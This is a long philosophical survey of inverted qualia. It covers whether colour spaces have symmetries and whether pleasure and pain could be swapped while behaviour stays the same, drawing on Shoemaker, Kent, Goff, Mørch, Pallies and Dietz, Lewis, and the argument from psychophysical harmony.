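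The philosopher Jonathan Cohen makes two objections to the argument from asymmetry. The first, which also underlies Shoemaker's and Block's replies, is that the asymmetries are contingent. The second, which applies even to human beings, is that the asymmetries leave other transformations open. Palmer's list covers rearrangements of the colours we have, but a transformation could instead replace them all, as in the last row of the table above. A duplicate with an alien set of colours, arranged exactly as ours are, would satisfy the mirroring premise however asymmetric the arrangement was. Shoemaker accepts this possibility and denies that two creatures whose experience spaces have the same structure must have the same experiences.

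The main support for the claim that such creatures are possible is that we can describe them. Hardin doubts that this is enough, and Ross reads him as suggesting either that philosophers shouldn't speculate about mere possibilities or that colour science should constrain the possibilities they consider. Ross finds the first suggestion too dismissive, since nobody yet has a scientific account of how colours feel and considering possibilities is one way to work towards one. The second is harder to answer. Chemistry gives us a reason to reject the story about gold with a different atomic number, but at present no science of experience could give us a reason to accept or reject a story about evenly arranged greys.

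### Must every quality space be asymmetrical?

Kalderon and Hilbert (2000), in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, hold that no version of the inverted spectrum argument is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they claim that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". If so, Shoemaker's evenly arranged greys are as impossible as a round square, and moving the argument from humans to other creatures doesn't help.

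Their theory of colour experience makes the claim more natural than it first sounds. As Shoemaker presents it, the theory identifies what a colour experience is like with its position in the creature's colour space. If a symmetry exchanged two positions, they would have the same relations to everything else, so nothing structural would distinguish them, and the theory might seem to assign them the same quality. On that reading, two different qualities could never be exchangeable, and a creature with a symmetrical space would have fewer colours than it seemed to have.

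This argument can't persuade anyone who believes in inversion, because it assumes the theory that inversion is supposed to refute. It also has a gap, because two things can be exchangeable without being identical. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and exchanging them throughout the complex numbers preserves every sum and product. They are still different numbers, since their difference isn't zero. In the same way, black and white could be exchangeable and still be two qualities, as far apart as any two in the space can be.

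Small examples also make the general claim hard to accept. If a creature has only two visual qualities, swapping them preserves the one difference between them. If it has three, swapping red and orange preserves the differences whenever both are equally far from blue. Someone could object that such creatures are impossible, or that relations other than similarity also matter, such as red's association with blood. But learned associations go with the role an experience plays. If an inverted twin sees blood as green, the green look reminds the twin of blood, so the inversion preserves the association. Only relations that belong to the qualities themselves, however a creature uses them, could rule out the swap, and nobody has shown that every possible set of qualities has enough of those relations.

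### Measuring the ambiguity

If some quality spaces do have symmetries, the next question is how much those symmetries leave undetermined. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019) defines qualia as the "non-collatable" aspects of experience, meaning those for which no reasonable method would establish whether two people in an experiment both have them. People can still recognise their own qualia when they recur and give them private labels. They can also share the relations between qualia, as when two people agree that one colour is more like a second than a third.

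Someone translating private labels from one person to another can rely only on the shared relations. A translation that preserves those relations works equally well after a symmetry rearranges one person's labels. Kleiner therefore uses the automorphism group, which contains all the symmetries of the experience space, to measure the ambiguity in references to qualia. If Palmer's three swaps were exact symmetries of human colour, they would form a group of four together with the map that moves nothing, but the ambiguity would vary from colour to colour.

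| One person's label | Colours it could stand for in another person | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Middle grey | Middle grey | 1 |
| Red | Red or green | 2 |
| Yellow | Yellow or blue | 2 |
| Orange | Orange, yellow-green, purple or blue-green | 4 |

Mathematicians call each set of candidates an orbit. Even with symmetries in the space, some references would be unambiguous, but red could be narrowed only to two candidates. If the real asymmetries break all three swaps, every orbit contains only one colour and the labels translate without ambiguity.

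If colour space has no symmetry, whether red is still a quale by Kleiner's definition depends on whether finding the colour with the same position is a way of finding the same aspect of experience. The symmetry group measures exactly how much ambiguity there is among the colours in one space. It doesn't compare that space with an alien one that has the same structure, whose group would also have only one member. So even when the structure picks out each colour uniquely, it may still leave out something about the experience.

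### Why bare structure is too cheap

A claim about structure can also be too weak to mean much. The mathematician Max Newman pointed this out in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. For example, if we define the "gap" between a spoon and a fork as 2, between the spoon and a knife as 5, and between the fork and the knife as 6, the cutlery has exactly the same structure as the three colours with differences of 2, 5 and 6.

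The trick works with any three objects, because in mathematics any assignment of numbers to pairs counts as a relation. A structure of 93 colours could likewise be imposed on 93 pebbles. So if we are told only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a person's experiences, we learn only how many experiences there are.

The mirroring premise therefore has to name a particular relation among experiences, felt resemblance, and require that it match the functional one. If the premise required only that some relation match, any large enough set of experiences would satisfy it, including inverted ones. In the table of duplicates, the experiences of the person who sees orange as red and red as orange would satisfy it under an invented relation on which the differences are 2, 5 and 6.

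Shoemaker notices the same thing about colours in the world. He says similarity is easy to find, because any ordering of properties yields a sense in which neighbours in the order are similar. He counts a similarity as genuine if the things that have it are alike in what they can cause. The "gap" between a spoon and a fork fails this test because it makes no difference to what either can do. De Blanc's method passes because it matches states by the transitions and signals they produce.

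To avoid Newman's problem, structuralists who say that experience is structure have to specify which relation has the structure. This concedes to their critics that the structure isn't enough by itself. They can choose felt resemblance, but we seem to understand that relation because we know from experience what it is like for two colours to resemble each other. They can appeal to causation instead, as functionalists do, but causation is also a particular relation that the structure alone doesn't identify.

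### The twin who turns colours the wrong way

Group theory can also show what inverted duplicates could do with their colours. In a simple model, every point in the visual field has an amount of red, green and blue. These three colour channels can be rearranged in six ways: leaving them alone, swapping any of the three pairs, or rotating all three in either direction. The model assumes that the channels are perfectly interchangeable, which they aren't in people. If the twin has red and blue swapped, blood looks to the twin as the sea looks to the original.

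Someone tells them both to imagine their visual field with the colours rotated: "Make red things look green, green things look blue, and blue things look red." The original does so. The twin takes "red" to mean the look of blood, which is blue for the twin, and "blue" to mean the look of the sea, which is red for the twin.

| Instruction | What the original does | What the twin does |
|---|---|---|
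| Turn red into green | Red becomes green | Blue becomes green |
| Turn green into blue | Green becomes blue | Green becomes red |
| Turn blue into red | Blue becomes red | Red becomes blue |

The original sends red to green, green to blue and blue to red. The twin sends red to blue, blue to green and green to red, which is the opposite rotation. Both have followed the instruction and would describe the result in the same words.

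The reason is that sr = r⁻¹s, where s is the swap and r is the rotation. If the original's field starts as x, the twin's starts as s(x). After their rotations, the original's field is r(x) and the twin's is r⁻¹(s(x)), which equals s(r(x)). So the twin's colours are still the original's with red and blue swapped, and the two can go on behaving alike. If the twin had performed the same rotation as the original, its field would have become r(s(x)), which equals s(r⁻¹(x)), the field of a twin whose original had turned the colours the other way. The twin would then describe an imagined strawberry as blue while the original described it as green, and they would no longer be functional duplicates.

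The general condition is called equivariance. An operation f on images is equivariant if, for every rearrangement g of the channels,

f(g(x)) = g(f(x)).

An equivariant operation gives the same result whether the channels are rearranged before or after it. Turning an image grey passes this test, and so does dimming all three channels equally. An operation can even find the strongest channel at one point, swap the other two throughout the image, and still pass. Rotating the channels fails because, given only a patch of pure red, an equivariant operation cannot produce pure green instead of pure blue when nothing in the patch distinguishes the two.

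Printing the word "red" whenever the red channel is strongest also fails, so the twins must use comparison to name colours alike. Each matches the present look of a tomato to a remembered look of blood. The swap has changed both looks in the same way, so the twins give the same answer. Differences between colours can affect what the twins do, but the individual qualities can't do so by themselves.

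The model leaves inversion possible, since it describes a consistent way for inverted twins to live identical lives. But it shows that the twins couldn't both carry out the same inner change of colours if asked, as one might naturally assume. It also shows that the individual qualities would contribute little, because everything the twins say and do depends only on facts that survive the swap.

### Should isomorphic networks feel the same?

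Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, gives a reason to doubt that symmetrical qualities exist. In a debate about whether conscious observation causes changes in quantum systems, David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen had suggested that seeing a blue screen and seeing a green one might involve equal amounts of consciousness. Kent thinks this seems plausible because we imagine the two experiences as the same thing with the colours exchanged.

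If a theory assigns experiences to the states of information-processing networks, a symmetry between blue and green experiences should have a counterpart in the brain. Kent asks us to imagine learning that the brain processes blue and green through quite unrelated pathways. We would then begin to doubt that the experiences are as closely related as they seem. So suppose the network has an exact symmetry, meaning that we can permute its parts so that the state for blue becomes the state for green and the probabilities of everything that happens next stay the same.

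The two states are now isomorphic, and Kent sees nothing about them that could make one feel blue and the other green. They differ only in where the active parts are, and it would be arbitrary if moving the activity one millimetre to the left changed the colour. Integrated information theory gives isomorphic states the same experience, and Kent considers this natural for any theory of the kind. He describes a device that signals one part of a network when it detects blue light and an identical part when it detects green. On this theory, the device would have the same experience in both cases.

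If the symmetry is exact, there are not two colours to exchange, and if it is only approximate, the small departures from it may be what makes blue and green feel different. Kent thinks human brains are far from exact symmetry anyway, because each colour comes with its own memories and associations. He concludes that symmetries are unlikely to relate any familiar qualities, including pleasure and pain. Exchanging blue and green might be less like exchanging positive and negative charge than like exchanging carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, whose formulas look alike to someone who knows no chemistry.

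Kent makes the same argument about left and right. A creature with a perfectly symmetrical nervous system might turn towards a touch on either side, but it would have no distinct "leftish" and "rightish" sensations. Kent thinks we feel the two sides differently because our bodies and brains are lopsided.

This strengthens Kalderon and Hilbert's case, since it comes from a general requirement on theories rather than from their account of colour. It also counts against Shoemaker's example of evenly arranged greys. On Kent's view, if the creature's whole field turned from black to white and the two brain states were exactly isomorphic, its experience wouldn't change, although it might act differently. A field that was half black and half white is a harder case, because the halves could still look different from each other, as i differs from −i. But exchanging the two shades would give an isomorphic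 state and so the same experience, and neither half would be the one that really looked black.

The weak point in Kent's argument is the assumption that a network's structure determines its experience. Shoemaker identifies individual qualities with properties of the nervous system, so he can say that two isomorphic states differ in colour because they differ physically. Kent replies that if the physical details matter, the network model was incomplete and a deeper model should include them. But once the deeper model includes what the parts are made of, two systems can be functional duplicates without being isomorphic in the required sense. Kent's argument therefore supports functionalism only if function is the right level for describing the network. The argument does show that anyone who adopts such a network theory can't also rely on symmetrical qualities to make inversion seem plausible.

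### A difference that nobody could register

If two people's colours differed by a perfect symmetry, and every operation of their minds preserved it, no experiment would reveal the difference. Some philosophers conclude that there is no difference. Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, argues that qualia consist only of their geometry and their function. He compares inversion to a puzzle that Gottfried Leibniz raised for Isaac Newton, who believed in absolute space, about whether anyone would notice if everything in the universe began to drift in one direction at a mile a day. Physicists speak of "gauge freedom" when a description can change without any change in what it describes, and Liu thinks that exchanging red and green throughout a mind is such a change. In discussing the physics, he concedes that this interpretation doesn't strictly follow from the experimental facts.

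Schoettle reaches a similar view in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum* by imagining a person who wakes every morning and says, "Wow! The colors of everything have switched again today." The person and the surroundings are physically identical each day, but Schoettle holds that the words express a different proposition each time. He takes this to support Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap, who held that relations of similarity and difference are fundamental and that there is no redness or greenness apart from the things we call red and green.

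But inversion is easy to imagine, and those who deny it need to explain why. One explanation is that people imagine it from a position nobody occupies. To imagine the twin's experience, someone pictures a red tomato, then a green one, and notices that they differ. Both images are in one mind, which can compare them, but the supposed difference between the twins is between experiences in separate minds. If surgeons joined the twins' visual systems, connecting each part to its functional counterpart, the joined system would still report that blood looked the same through both. People imagine a difference between two colours for one person, and this may make a difference between persons seem vivid when none exists.

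Defenders of intrinsic qualities accept that no such report is possible but deny that this settles anything. They ask us to compare two worlds with the same physics and the same relations among experiences. In one world the quality in the red position is the one we know, and in the other it is something else. No inhabitant could tell which of the two worlds they were in, but the defenders think this only limits what inhabitants can find out, and that the worlds still differ. They also argue that a structure must be a structure of something. Newman's problem partly supports them, because a description that specifies neither the relations nor what they relate gives us very little information.

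The two sides also use the term "red experience" differently. Structuralists use it for whatever state people normally have when they look at tomatoes and stop signs, so both twins have red experiences by definition. Defenders of intrinsic qualities use it for the particular quality that fills that role in us, as "gold" names a particular metal and not whatever is yellow and valuable. Neither usage shows whether a different quality could have filled the role.

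The view that colour qualities are intrinsic faces two difficulties. If the three-channel twin could have any of six arrangements of colours while its body stayed the same, it is hard to see why that one body shouldn't contain six perceivers, each with its own arrangement. Nothing the body did would be evidence for or against them. Ross raises the other difficulty by changing Block's surgery story. Years after the operation, a surgeon finds that the patient's brain has undone the changes and is physically just as it was, yet strawberries still look green to the patient. If being able to imagine inversion easily proved that function doesn't determine colour, being able to imagine this easily would prove that the brain's physical state doesn't either. Block and Shoemaker both reject that conclusion, so they need a reason to trust imagination about inversion but not about Ross's patient.

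Undetectable differences in colour experience would also limit what people can know about each other. Only brain science could reveal how things look to somebody else, and on some views even that couldn't. Shoemaker admits the problem but thinks it affects only the individual quality of experiences. On his view, beliefs, desires and the similarities among experiences all show in behaviour, because they depend on function.

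## Could pleasure and pain be exchanged while behaviour stayed the same?

Two people could differ in how colours look to them without either being worse off, but exchanging someone's pleasure and pain could make them worse off. In *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist*, the philosopher Philip Goff imagines a man called Inverted Ian, who lives in a universe where pain makes people pursue things and pleasure makes them avoid things. Eating, drinking and sex are agony for Ian, but he keeps seeking them out, for no further purpose. Being stabbed gives him great pleasure, and he takes every care to avoid it. To an observer, he behaves like any normal human being.

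Most people can imagine someone who sees red as green, but many of them think the idea of Ian is nonsense. They disagree about whether he is impossible or just very strange.

### Two exchanges with similar names

Ian is a case of valence inversion, in which pleasant and unpleasant feelings change places while functional organisation stays the same. Guy Kahane and Daniel Haybron use the similar term "hedonic inversion" for something nearly opposite. In their scenario, two people have experiences that feel the same in every detail, but one enjoys life and the other is miserable because they have opposite attitudes to those experiences. Haybron presents the case for total inversion of this kind but does not ultimately endorse it.

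| | Valence inversion | Hedonic inversion |
|---|---|---|
| What the two people share | Functional organisation, and therefore behaviour | Everything about how their experiences feel |
| What differs | Whether their experiences feel good or bad | Whether they are drawn to their experiences or averse to them |
| Result | One eats happily, and the other eats just as eagerly in agony | One finds a feeling of despair unpleasant, and the other finds it pleasant |

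Which of these could happen depends on what makes an experience pleasant. *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, by Pallies and Dietz, compares two answers. According to the phenomenological theory, drinking coffee gives you pleasure because of how it feels. According to the attitude theory, it does so because you desire, like or favour what is happening. Pallies and Dietz use "attraction" for whichever attitude belongs in the best version of the attitude theory.

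### Amy's good day and Bob's bad one

Pallies and Dietz ask attitude theorists whether attraction has to come with any particular feeling. Suppose it doesn't, and being attracted to something just means being disposed to try to continue it. Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park, riding rollercoasters and joking with friends. Twin Amy's day feels exactly the same, including the rush from the rides and the warm tingle from the jokes, but she isn't disposed to continue any of it. The theory then implies that she gets no pleasure from her day. If she is instead disposed to end everything that Amy is disposed to continue, the theory implies that her day is miserable.

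Bob's case makes this harder to accept. He has painful haemorrhoids, loses his job, walks home in freezing rain, breaks a toe and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. Twin Bob's day feels the same, including the inner voice telling him that he is a fraud, but his dispositions are the reverse of Bob's. According to the theory, Twin Bob has had a delightful day. Pallies and Dietz say they don't know what it would mean for this to be true. They also point out that Twin Bob's feelings are hard to describe, because either despair can be pleasant or a feeling can be exactly like despair without being despair.

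Attitude theorists could answer that dispositions affect experience. Someone who wants to keep riding will wonder which queue is shortest, while someone who wants to leave will picture being back at home. But this only makes it unlikely, not impossible, that two people with opposite attitudes have exactly the same experience. If the connection is necessary, then attraction does come with a particular feeling after all. Ordinary differences in taste don't show that such pairs exist, either. A beer lover and a beer hater may taste the same thing, but the hater probably also feels disgust, so their whole experiences differ.

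The other option is to accept that attraction always comes with some feeling. Twin Amy then can't feel exactly as Amy does, and the problem disappears. But attitude theorists have usually rejected the phenomenological theory because they think pleasures have no feeling in common. Derek Parfit's examples included quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, working out a hard problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. If these have no common feeling of pleasure, it is hard to see how they could have a common feeling of attraction. An attitude theorist might say that there are several feelings of attraction, which don't resemble each other but all dispose people to continue what they are doing. But a phenomenological theorist can say the same about feelings of pleasure.

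The argument against Twin Bob rests on an intuition, and Pallies and Dietz admit that they can only remind doubters of the case. But they need only claim that two people can't differ enormously in how pleasant their lives are without some difference in how their lives feel. This claim is easier to believe than any particular theory of pleasure.

The table applies their distinction to Ian as well as to Twin Bob.

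| What makes an experience pleasant | Could Ian exist? | Could Twin Bob exist? |
|---|---|---|
| How it feels, if function doesn't determine feeling | Yes, unless feelings have their effects by nature | No |
| How it feels, if function does determine feeling | No | No |
| An attitude that is purely functional and needs no particular feeling | No | Yes |
| An attitude that always comes with certain feelings | Only if function doesn't determine the attitude | No |

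In the third row, Ian's dinner could feel any way at all to him, even exactly as torture feels to us. The theory still implies that he enjoys it, because he is attracted to it. So the simplest attitude theory rules out Ian's case only by allowing Twin Bob's.

### Goff's three statements

Goff sees two ways to explain what is wrong with Ian. The description might contain a contradiction, like that of a married bachelor. That would follow from analytic functionalism, the view that words such as "pain" are defined by what the state does. Or Ian might be absurd because he does the opposite of what he has reason to do. That requires value objectivism, the view that pain gives anyone who feels it an objective reason to avoid what hurts. Goff concludes that these statements can't all be true:

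1. Analytic functionalism is false.
2. Value objectivism is false.
3. Inverted Ian is absurd.

The three conflict only if nothing but a contradiction or a failure to respond to objective reasons could make Ian absurd. Goff invites his readers to suggest something else that could.

One reader replied that Ian may seem absurd only because he is unfamiliar. A tree with blue leaves would seem absurd to someone who had never seen one, and nobody has met a person who strives for pain and shuns pleasure. Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Phenomenal Powers*, considers the similar idea that people associate pain with avoidance through long experience or by instinct. She replies that such associations don't usually stop us from imagining exceptions. Small children seem to expect one object to set another moving as soon as they collide, but adults can easily imagine a collision in which nothing happens. Her reply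 is good if Ian is unimaginable. But many philosophers think they can imagine him and find him only bizarre. For them, unfamiliarity could explain part of his strangeness, but not all of it, because a zombie is just as unfamiliar and doesn't seem foolish in the way Ian does.

Someone who denies objective value has a better answer. If Ian hates the pain and wants it to stop, he acts against his own wishes with every mouthful. We can call that absurd without supposing that pain is bad independently of anyone's attitude to it. Goff could respond that "act on your own wishes" is itself an objective requirement, but it is a much weaker one than the claim that pain gives everybody a reason to avoid it. It is harder to say what Ian wants. If wanting something means being disposed to pursue it, Ian wants his dinner, pain included, and isn't acting against his wishes. He acts against them only if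 wanting is partly a matter of feeling.

Ian might also be impossible without being contradictory, as gold with a different atomic number is. Goff equates rejecting analytic functionalism with believing in qualia, but many functionalists think it is a discovery, rather than a definition, that pain is identical to a functional state. They can say that Ian is impossible, but they would still have to explain why he seems absurd to people who have never heard of their theory. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, nobody found it absurd that it might not be.

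### Mad pain and Martian pain

Analytic functionalists also have to account for people whose pain doesn't play its usual role. In 1980 David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian whose pain plays the same role as ours but consists of the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis thought a good theory should allow both to be in pain, so it should not require pain to play its usual role in every individual or to be the same physical state in every species.

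He solved this by defining pain by the role a state usually plays in a population. The Martian is in pain because inflated cavities play that role among Martians. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays that role among human beings, even though the state doesn't play that role in him.

On Lewis's theory, if everyone in the universe were like Ian, the state that follows a stab wound and makes people avoid another would be pain by definition, so Goff has misdescribed it. But suppose only one of us were like Ian, and the brain state that is pain in everyone else followed his meals and made him eat more. He would resemble the madman, and the theory suggests that he would be in pain after meals. Lewis also considered an intermediate case, a small group of people in whom the states for pain and thirst had exchanged roles. He concluded that there was no fact of the matter about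 whether they felt pain or thirst, and he took the same view of inverted colours.

So even the theory that is supposed to rule Ian out as a contradiction allows for a single Ian whose brain differs from ours. On that theory, whether he suffers would depend on how many other people have brains like his. It is hard to believe that other people's brains could affect how his dinner feels to him, though the theory may still give a sensible rule for using the word "pain".

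### Does pain move us by how it feels?

Mørch identifies pain with the way it feels rather than defining it by what it does. She argues that this feeling by its nature makes people try to avoid it unless some other motive interferes. She calls this the phenomenal powers view.

She concedes that we can at least seem to imagine pain that happens to be followed by pursuit, or that some outside law connects with pursuit. But she thinks we can't imagine pain making someone pursue it because of how it feels. Her claim isn't true by definition, since assuming that pain has its effects because of how it feels leaves open what those effects are. Similarly, we can assume that massive objects have their effects by nature and still imagine a dropped stone rising.

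Mørch also imagines Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and knows almost nothing about it. After a sudden cure, Maya touches an electrified wire and is curious enough to endure the pain until the current stops. Mørch thinks Maya would know from this one experience that people try to avoid such a feeling, even though she hadn't tried to avoid it herself. A physicist can't tell what a new kind of particle will do from observing it once. Nobody can run the experiment with Maya, so it shows only what we expect her to know.

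People sometimes seek pain, but Mørch attributes this to other motives. Someone cleans a wound to prevent an infection, and masochists pursue particular pains in particular settings for the pleasure that comes with them. Pain asymbolia is a more difficult case, because patients report pain that doesn't hurt and that they have no inclination to avoid. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness and that these patients have only the sensation. Her claim then applies to pain that includes the unpleasantness. She takes unpleasantness to be a feeling that we can recognise in its own right. If the word just meant whatever people avoid, her claim would be trivial.

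If Mørch is right, Ian's pain can't attract him by how it feels. Goff says it attracts him because of the laws of his universe, and Mørch allows that we can seem to imagine cases like this. But she suggests that a perfect reasoner who had severe pain vividly in mind would find even this inconceivable, though she concedes that the claim is hard to demonstrate.

Another gap lies between trying and doing, since Mørch says only that pain makes people try to avoid it. A second Ian might try desperately to stop eating while his hand goes on lifting the fork, and try to cry for help but hear himself praising the cook. His pain would have the power she describes, but he would still look like a contented diner. Cutter and Crummett make a similar point in *Psychophysical Harmony*. They grant that feelings with radically different effects on the mind are difficult to imagine, but see nothing incoherent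 in pain that moves the particles of the brain in ways that don't help anybody avoid it. Mørch has to add that trying to do something tends to produce that action, either as a basic principle or because the will has a power of its own that we experience less clearly.

Goff's preferred explanation, in terms of reasons, doesn't rule Ian out. In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) describes a "yuck-yum inversion" in which oranges taste like rotten flesh but people gobble them up and say they taste great. He accepts that these people are rationally absurd but warns against confusing absurdity with impossibility. Mørch doubts that the absurdity even comes from reasons. She asks us to suppose that nothing has value and pain isn't bad. If Ian seemed absurd because he ignores his reasons, he should now be easier to imagine, but she finds that he isn't.

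### Is valence the sign of a learning signal?

A newer proposal would make valence inversion impossible by identifying valence with part of the process of learning. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, holds that the felt goodness or badness of an experience is the same thing as a signed evaluation of how an outcome compares with a goal. One standard version of such a signal is the temporal difference error,

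δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total reward the learner expected from its previous state, V(s′) is the total it expects from the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future reward. If a rat expected a reward of 5 and expects nothing more after this one, receiving 8 gives an error of +3 and receiving 2 gives an error of −3. The sign determines whether the rat becomes more or less likely to repeat what it did.

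Berg gives two arguments that signed evaluation and felt valence are identical. The first is an analogy with heat. Physicists concluded that heat and molecular motion are one thing, rather than two things that always occur together, because nothing required them to posit a second. Signed evaluation and felt valence can each be positive or negative, come in degrees and relate to goals, so Berg thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who separates them. The second argument is that "evaluation without feeling" is an empty phrase, because a system that registers an outcome as bad and learns to avoid it already fits the description of a system with negative valence.

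The second argument doesn't fit well with what Berg says about thermostats. A thermostat registers whether the temperature is above or below a target, but Berg denies that it feels anything, because it doesn't learn. If that is right, the idea of signed evaluation without feeling makes sense. The feeling must then depend on what the system does with the signal, and we can still ask why learning should bring feeling with it.

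The formula also doesn't match the theory exactly. Berg says that an agent which expects a large penalty and receives it is in a negative state. But if it expected −10, receives −10 and expects nothing more, then

δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0.

So valence can't be the temporal difference error. It would have to be some other comparison with the agent's goals, and Berg gives no formula for it.

A minus sign also cannot be what makes something feel bad. A program that learns by adding δ to its estimates would behave exactly the same if it stored −δ and subtracted it. Good outcomes would then have negative signals and bad outcomes positive ones. Similarly, the switched pigments of pseudonormal vision would reverse the signal for red without changing what that signal does. On the natural reading of Berg's thesis, valence depends on the signal's role. The thesis is then a form of functionalism and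 rules out Ian as other forms do.

Berg supports the identity with evidence that feelings change when evaluations do. In one study of a painkiller, the dose and the painful heat stayed the same, but the drug worked twice as well when people expected relief and not at all when they expected more pain. Berg also predicts that if researchers found the signals for good and bad in an AI system and reversed their sign, the system would learn to do worse and its reports of how it felt would reverse too. This would be a good test of whether one mechanism produces both the learning and the reports, but it couldn't detect valence inversion, because Ian's learning and reports are the same as ours. Someone who believes that feelings are separate from brain processes but connected to them by laws of nature would expect the same results as Berg in both experiments.

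### What natural selection can explain

Evolution seems to offer a simpler reason why we aren't like Ian. Burning, suffocation and hunger are painful, while eating and breathing are pleasant, and animals that felt otherwise would surely have died out. William James used this match between what feels good and what is good for us to argue against epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings are by-products of the brain that have no effects. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* presents his argument that, if epiphenomenalism were correct, nobody could explain why most of the things we enjoy are good for us and most of the things that hurt are harmful. *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* lists three features of our vital pleasures and pains that James took as signs of selection: their pattern is innate, it is systematically linked with preceding brain states, and it is the same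 in all human beings.

Natural selection works on what animals do, because their behaviour affects how many offspring they leave. If feelings have no effects, withdrawing a paw from a flame is equally useful whether the burn hurts, tickles or feels like nothing. Selection could produce the brain state that makes the animal withdraw its paw, but it could not favour one accompanying feeling over another.

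James concluded that feelings must have effects, but that isn't enough to rule out an exchange of pleasure and pain. In the following table, feelings cause behaviour in both worlds, though by opposite laws.

| Animal | How a burn feels | What the feeling makes it do | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal animal in our world | Painful | Withdraw | It survives |
| Mutant in our world | Pleasant | Stay in the fire | It dies |
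| Normal animal in Ian's world | Pleasant | Withdraw | It survives |
| Mutant in Ian's world | Painful | Stay in the fire | It dies |

Within each world, selection removes the mutants and leaves the animals whose feelings make them withdraw, but it doesn't operate between the worlds. According to *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, evolutionary explanations of our feelings presuppose that we aren't pain-pleasure inverts, just as they presuppose that there is life that can copy itself. If biologists assume that pain repels, they can explain why burns hurt, but they can't also use selection to explain why pain repels.

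Epiphenomenalists can make a matching assumption, that the laws of nature attach pain to whatever brain states produce avoidance. Selection then ensures that burns cause such a state, and the law ensures that the state hurts. This explanation of the pattern that impressed James is as good as the rival theory's, and each relies on one unexplained law. In *James's Evolutionary Argument*, William Robinson (2014) nevertheless defends James's formulation against the philosopher Joseph Corabi's criticisms and considers it still formidable.

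James would have an advantage if there were an independent reason to expect pain to repel rather than attract. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, argues that the way pain feels provides one. If pain repels by nature, Ian's world can't arise in the way the table supposes, and selection can then explain why harmful things hurt. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* defends James but finds Mørch's version of the argument unsatisfactory as it stands.

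### The argument from harmony

If feelings could have been paired with different functions, their good match looks like luck. Cutter and Crummett call this match psychophysical harmony. Pautz calls one part of it normative harmony, in which the brain states that make us avoid things accompany experiences that give us reason to avoid them. He thinks this is puzzling only if experiences are distinct from the physical and functional states they accompany, experiences give us reasons by their very nature, and physical events have complete physical causes. Cutter and Crummett think the last assumption isn't needed, because even if feelings do affect the brain, they could have affected it in the wrong ways.

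Experiences also match what people say about them, and here valence differs from colour. Cutter and Crummett accept that someone with inverted colours who reports a "reddish" experience is probably telling the truth, because that person's word "reddish" refers to their own experience of tomatoes. But if someone with inverted pleasure and pain is in agony and says "this experience is good in itself", that is plausibly false.

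Even if the brain causes both a feeling and the report of it, that doesn't explain why the report is true of the feeling. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One always crunches before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". The other makes a high sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A common mechanism inside each machine would explain why its words and sounds go together, but not why the second machine's words are true of its sounds.

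How lucky the match is depends on how we count the alternatives. If the laws assigned pleasure or pain separately to each of ten brain states, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, and only one would be right for all ten. If a single rule made all approach states feel one way and all avoidance states the other, there would be just two possibilities, our world and Ian's. Cutter and Crummett also count laws that would give us neutral feelings, or the same buzzing noise all the time, and they think the simplest laws would do this. Nobody knows the actual laws, so any figure for the odds is largely guesswork, but even odds of one in two would leave something to explain.

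Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is strong evidence for the existence of God or for some related view on which the universe is directed towards producing value, and they do not choose between these. The writer in Scientific American calls the appeal to God "a bit of an overreaction" and prefers laws of nature that work towards future goals. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Joseph Schmid also asks why the laws connecting matter and mind apply to the states of our universe at all, and so why there are any experiences.

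### How physicalists answer

In *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, Montesinos, Lawal and colleagues survey the views that avoid the argument. Some physicalists deny that feelings and functions are two separate things that need to match. Daniel Dennett regarded consciousness as a large collection of capacities, so two people who share all their capacities and dispositions cannot differ in their feelings. Others say that we can be mistaken about what we are imagining. Someone who tries to imagine water without hydrogen is actually imagining a different liquid that looks like water. Similarly, someone who tries to imagine Ian may be picturing a man with a compulsion, who is in pain and longs to stop. That man differs from us in function, so he is not a counterexample to functionalism.

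Pautz explains that identity theorists escape his version of the problem because, if pain is a brain state, there aren't two things whose agreement could be a coincidence. Physicalists who say only that brain states necessarily give rise to feelings distinct from them still face the problem. They have a long list of basic connections, all of which happen to be harmonious, and calling the connections necessary doesn't explain why they are all harmonious.

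Cutter and Crummett think that even the identity theory gives physicalists little help. Functionalism about pain says that pain is some functional state. Before we investigate, that state could turn out to produce either avoidance or pursuit, and they see no reason to expect avoidance. So they think harmony should surprise a functionalist as much as a dualist, who believes that feelings and physical states are separate. This assumes that we could know what pain is and still wonder whether it makes people avoid things. Analytic functionalists deny that, and Mørch denies it in a different way. Whether harmony is surprising therefore depends on whether Ian is conceivable, which the argument can't settle.

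People who deny objective value can reject the claim that pain gives us reasons, and with it the normative part of the harmony. They can still say that pain is bad in the sense that they dislike it. But rejecting the claim removes only part of the puzzle, because we can describe the match between feeling and behaviour without mentioning value. Experiences that feel the way burns feel to us go with withdrawal, when they might have gone with pursuit.

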